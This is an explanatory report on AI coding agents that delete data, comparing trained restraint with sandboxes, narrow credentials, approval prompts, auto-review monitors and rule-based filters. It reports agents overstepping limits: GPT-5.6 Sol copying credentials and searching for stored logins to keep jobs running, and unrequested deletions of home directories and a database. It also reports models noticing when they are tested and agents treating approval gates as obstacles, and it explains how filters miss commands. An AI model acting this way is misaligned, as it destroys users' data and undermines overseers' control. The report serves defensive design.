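A model can therefore score well on one destructive-action test while overreaching more. The test places edits in the agent's workspace and checks whether they survive. Copying credentials to another machine, as Sol did to keep a data pipeline running, would not affect the score. Training for persistence may also have weakened restraint in situations that the safety training didn't include, though OpenAI hasn't published an experiment isolating this effect.

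A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes test scores less reliable. OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning for remarks that someone might be grading or monitoring them. On a set of alignment tests, it found more of these remarks for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, but it found very few in simulations of real use. The simulations are therefore probably a better guide to conduct at work, even though their scores are less precise.

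### Which practices these experiments cover

The SFT and DPO results come from Kovalenko and Redchych. DPO learns from fixed pairs rather than from the model's own attempts. OpenAI clearly describes reinforcement learning for the conflicting edits, but for the confirmation policies and the undoing of work it reports only that it trained the models.

| Practice | What the researchers measured | Training |
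|---|---|---|
| Change approval | Confirmation before a destructive call | SFT, DPO |
| Change approval | Following a stated confirmation policy | Method not stated |
| Limiting blast radius | Changes to unrelated data | SFT, DPO |
| Limiting blast radius | Keeping a user's conflicting edits | RL |
| Rollback | Undoing only the agent's own work | Method not stated |
| Staged rollout | Nothing | – |
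| Freeze window | Nothing | – |
| Two-person rule | Nothing | – |

Even the practices these experiments cover are tested only in part. Getting confirmation from a scripted user who always agrees is a small part of change approval, which also requires the agent to find the right person to ask and do only what that person approved. The blast-radius measurements track changes to the wrong records, but not whether the agent narrowed its credentials or target beforehand.

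The missing practices would be harder to test, because most of them take place over time. Testing a canary release requires a fault that appears only after the first few servers have changed, and testing a change freeze requires an announcement that the agent has to look up. Both are possible in a world like EffectWorld, where a program already controls the state of every record. The EffectWorld paper suggests using its replay program as the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward would have to include task success, or a model could score well by doing almost nothing, as Falcon3-3B did.

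### Demonstrations that give reasons

When recording demonstrations for training, a developer can include only the agent's careful actions or add a sentence explaining each one. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* reports that training on the reasoning didn't consistently improve tool calls. Neither Kovalenko and Redchych nor OpenAI's system cards compare demonstrations with and without reasons.

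The failure in the shop suggests why stated reasons might help with risky changes in particular. If the agent in the office writes "this can't be undone, so I need a yes first" before both deleting an event and sending an email, the two demonstrations share a step that doesn't depend on either tool's name. A model that learned this step might also write it before placing an order, and then ask for approval. Without the sentence, the model has to infer what the two tools have in common.

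A small experiment could test the idea. A researcher could train one model on the office demonstrations as they are and another on the same demonstrations with a reason added before each confirmation, then count unconfirmed purchases in the shop. A third model, trained with equally long but irrelevant sentences in place of the reasons, would show whether any gain came from the reasons or just from writing more before acting. Each version would need several training runs because changing the random seed moved the count so much.

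## Trained conduct and external permission systems

Even very good demonstrations only make an agent more likely to ask before placing an order. A shop that wants no unconfirmed orders can have its payment system reject any order that lacks the customer's confirmation.

That payment system is a gate. It allows or blocks each call based on the call itself and any facts it can look up, such as whose login sent the call. If a harmful call and a harmless one match on all of these, the gate will either block the harmless call or allow the harmful one.

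A trained habit draws on the agent's whole context, including the user's request, the documents it has read and the results of earlier commands. The agent can therefore run a deletion on a demo copy and decline to run the same command on a production database. But a model samples its actions from probabilities, so the same context can lead to a careful action in one run and a careless one in the next. The context can also mislead the agent, which may delete a folder because it mistakes it for a temporary one.

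Sometimes a gate has better information than the agent. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer in the Windows junctions accident had told the agent to leave his working files alone, and ten of its eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. The agent had the user's instructions but no information about where the folders led. The operating system had that information, and a rule against writing to the live folder would have applied to each file's real location.

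### Kinds of gate

A sandbox confines an agent's commands to a limited area. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the default sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, blocks network access and edits outside the project's folder when Codex runs on a user's own computer. Because the sandbox restricts effects, the same limits apply whether the agent tries to delete a file with a shell command or a Python program. However, it doesn't prevent bad edits inside the folder, and users can approve running a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside.

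Narrow credentials set the limit at the service the agent contacts. For example, a database login might read every table but write to only one, which protects the database even from an agent with no sandbox. A folder limit on a laptop, by contrast, doesn't protect remote machines the agent may contact, such as the virtual machines that GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up by mistake.

An approval prompt holds a call until somebody answers. Its protection depends on how carefully that person reads the request, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to Claw Times, this reviewer considers the user's intent and the likely impact,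 and blocks destructive operations and exposure of credentials. The reviewer's judgement is also trained conduct, so it has a failure rate.

A reviewer can judge an agent's actions better if it can also read the agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests for the GPT-5.6 card, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which makes them easier to catch. But an agent that mistakes a real folder for a temporary one will describe deleting it as a harmless cleanup, and the reviewer may believe it.

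Rule-based interception compares each command with a list of patterns, such as `rm -rf` (delete a folder and everything in it) or `git reset --hard` (discard uncommitted changes). It is fast and predictable, but a deletion can be written in many ways, and the list can miss some of them. It may also check a command before the shell, the program that runs commands, replaces variables with their values.

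The Model Context Protocol's tool hints don't block anything by themselves. In the protocol's 2025 versions, a tool's maker can attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the maker leaves them out, the cautious defaults treat the tool as able to write and destroy data. The program that connects the model to the tool can use the hints to decide when to show a permission prompt, or ignore them.

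A "read-only" label on a tool is only a hint, and nothing in the protocol stops a tool with that label from deleting a table. Under the protocol, client programs should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Judging by the Reversibility Classes registry, some hints are probably wrong. A sensible rule is to let a hint add a check but never remove one.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. An advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the change, whereas an effective gate connects the decision to a mechanism that blocks the change. A team can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless change and checking whether the agent can still make it. Documentation alone doesn't block a change. Bilal and colleagues note that an agent card, a document that can list an agent's obligations, doesn't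 enforce them.

### The Codex file deletions

In the week of 14 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the agent decided to run "destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent working for the first), which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

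Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor auto-review switched on. The model tried to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary directory, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

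`$HOME` normally holds the path to the user's personal folder. Suppose an agent points it to a scratch folder in one command and runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the next. If the second command runs in a new shell, the variable has its original value again, and the agent deletes the user's personal folder instead. The deletion command is the same either way, so a filter that checks only its text can't tell which folder it will delete. The agent can't tell either if it believes its change is still in effect.

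This explanation fits the lost home directories better than it fits Lemos's database, because a wrong value for `$HOME` wouldn't by itself make an agent run destructive tests on production. The incidents probably involved at least two kinds of error.

Vaughan writes that every reported incident happened in full access mode without a sandbox. On its own, this is weak evidence that a sandbox would have helped, because the share of users who work in this mode is unknown. The sandbox's design is better evidence. A home directory lies outside the project's folder, so the default sandbox should have blocked the deletion. With network access off, the agent also couldn't have reached a remote database.

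A September 2026 post in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac emptied on the day the poster and the friend installed Codex. The sandbox was limited to one subfolder, the app was set to ask for approval, and the session log contained no command that deleted or moved the folder. Either the log was incomplete or something other than the agent's commands removed the files, in which case a gate on those commands wouldn't have helped.

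On 4 August, a Windows user asked Codex to audit old session files, and it deleted the user's home directory. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the deletion command to Codex's own safety instructions. A session file contained a copy of them, and the shell ran part of that text as code. More caution about deletions might not have helped, because the agent was only supposed to examine files. A sandbox that covered the home directory would have limited the damage wherever the command came from.

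### How OpenAI combined its fixes

In July, Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (standing instructions to the model), guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the program around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI didn't want the system to behave this way even in full access mode, so the company didn't treat users' settings as a complete excuse.

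Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a short second-hand summary, reports that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

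The instruction changes what happens when the agent makes the same mistake again. If the agent invents a new variable, such as `SCRATCH_7F`, and its value is lost, `rm -rf "$SCRATCH_7F"` deletes nothing because the variable is empty. The instruction isn't foolproof, since with `/*` added after the name, the same mistake would target everything on the disk. An automatic check could catch both versions by working out the real target just before the deletion. Training could protect people who use the model in other companies' tools, which may have neither the instruction nor the check.

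OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 not to need prompts urging caution, but within weeks of release the company was adding instructions again. The model's score for avoiding overwrites gave little warning of the July deletions, because that test covers only the agent's workspace and the deletions were in folders the agent had no reason to touch.

Because OpenAI used several measures together, outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed. Complaints have continued. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger blames Codex with the newer GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage. The report suggests that fixes aimed at file deletion leave other risks in place. It doesn't show that those fixes failed, because it is a single unverified account of a different kind of accident.

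### What a failure rate leaves behind

Suppose training has reduced an agent's failure rate to 1 in 10,000 risky actions, and that users' agents take a million such actions in all. The expected number of failures is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

If the failures are independent, the total will almost always be between 70 and 130, and the chance of having none is effectively zero. In practice they may cluster, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake, as happened with `$HOME`. More training might reduce the 100 to 10, but it doesn't limit how bad each one is. With a working sandbox, the worst the agent can do to the user's files is destroy the project.

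It is also hard to show that a failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 test actions in a row without a failure to be 95% confident, and the result would hold only for actions like those in the test.

Permission gates are easier to check than trained conduct. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, one line of the company's own configuration limits Codex to two modes, one read-only and one that can write only within the workspace. An auditor can read that line, try a forbidden write, and expect the same result tomorrow, but nobody can find a comparable line in a model's weights.

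A gate can also prevent harm when the agent makes a correct judgement at one step but fails to apply it at the next. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how a developer, Sebastien Guillemot, asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files. While testing the script, Claude correctly identified his home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. An operating system rule protecting the directory would have applied to the cleanup step too.

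Still, a low failure rate is worth a great deal when gates have gaps. If N is the number of risky actions, f the agent's failure rate and c the share of failures that the gates stop, the failures that get through are

N × f × (1 − c).

If gates stop 90% of failures, an agent that fails once in 100 risky actions still causes 1,000 failures per million actions, while one that fails once in 10,000 causes 10. The real gain from the lower failure rate is probably smaller. Training tends to remove the obvious mistakes that gates also catch, so gates may stop a smaller share of the failures that remain. If the only gate is a permission prompt that people refuse 13.6% of the time, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 86 of the second agent's 100 failures per million actions get through. Where nobody has installed a gate, the agent's conduct is the only protection.

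### What gates miss

The main weakness of gates is that someone has to anticipate the danger and leave the gate on. PocketOS lost its database through an API call that skipped the delay on Railway's website. Users also have a reason to remove gates. Trębacz and colleagues explain that, before auto-review, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access. A company can stop its staff from choosing full access, as OpenAI's configuration does, but people who work alone set their own permissions.

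An agent may also look for a way around a gate. Claw Times quotes OpenAI as saying that training an agent to complete tasks "creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome." GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it searched for stored credentials to restart a stalled job. A limit on the database itself is much harder to avoid than a filter on the agent's commands, but it doesn't help if the agent finds another login that the database accepts. Every gate is more effective when the agent accepts and reports refusals, and when it gives approvers the evidence that a raw command leaves out.

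An agent could become careless if it assumes that gates will block anything dangerous. Developers should therefore train agents to behave as if no gate existed.

### Dividing the five practices

In general, a permission gate should enforce a rule if the rule can be stated in terms of the tool call and a few known facts, and if breaking it even once would be too harmful. The agent's trained conduct should cover whatever depends on what a change means.

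| Practice | In the agent's conduct | In a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Change approval | Recognising that a change needs consent, and writing the request | Refusing a change without matching consent |
| Staged rollout | Choosing the sample and interpreting the results | Limits on stage size, minimum waits, automatic stops |
| Freeze window | Finding unenforced freezes, and preparing work for later | Refusing writes until the freeze ends |
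| Limiting blast radius | Finding the real target and choosing the narrowest action | Sandboxes, narrow credentials, protected backups |
| Two-person rule | Gathering evidence and waiting | Requiring two separate identities |

A permission gate can record exactly which changes a person approved. If a user's consent creates a permission to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, a call to delete machine 5 fails, even if the agent thinks the substitution is reasonable. If the approved machines are missing, the agent has to ask the user about them, because the gate can't write a useful question. The agent also has to notice when a change needs consent even though nobody put it on a list.

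In a staged rollout, a deployment system can enforce the size of each stage and the waiting time, but choosing ten records that differ in the right ways requires knowledge of the data. The agent should interpret a failed canary, but it shouldn't be able to overrule an automatic stop, because it may be biased towards finishing.

External gates should be the main way to enforce a change freeze, because a freeze has exact dates and named systems, and an agent's note of it can be lost when its context is compacted. A database that refuses all writes also blocks commands that an agent mistakes for harmless ones. In the Replit case, the freeze existed only as instructions. Many small organisations also rely on instructions alone, so an agent still needs the habit of checking for a freeze.

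An external permission gate should set the outer limit on blast radius, because an agent that is wrong about its target will also be wrong about how far the damage can reach. Within that limit, an agent allowed to delete customer accounts can still delete the wrong ones, so it has to identify and count them first. The agent should save the prior state, because it knows what it is about to overwrite, and the organisation should protect that copy with a separate credential.

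The permission system has to enforce almost all of a two-person rule, since a trained habit governs only one party. The system should require approvals from two different people's accounts and give the agent access to neither. The agent's conduct determines how much evidence the second person sees.

Organisations will want to loosen some of these gates as agents improve. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, not counting success in one class as evidence for another, and permanently keeping a minimum set of approvals. After an agent has deleted temporary files 300 times without error, a team might reasonably stop requiring approval for those deletions, but it has learned almost nothing about how the agent would handle a customer database.
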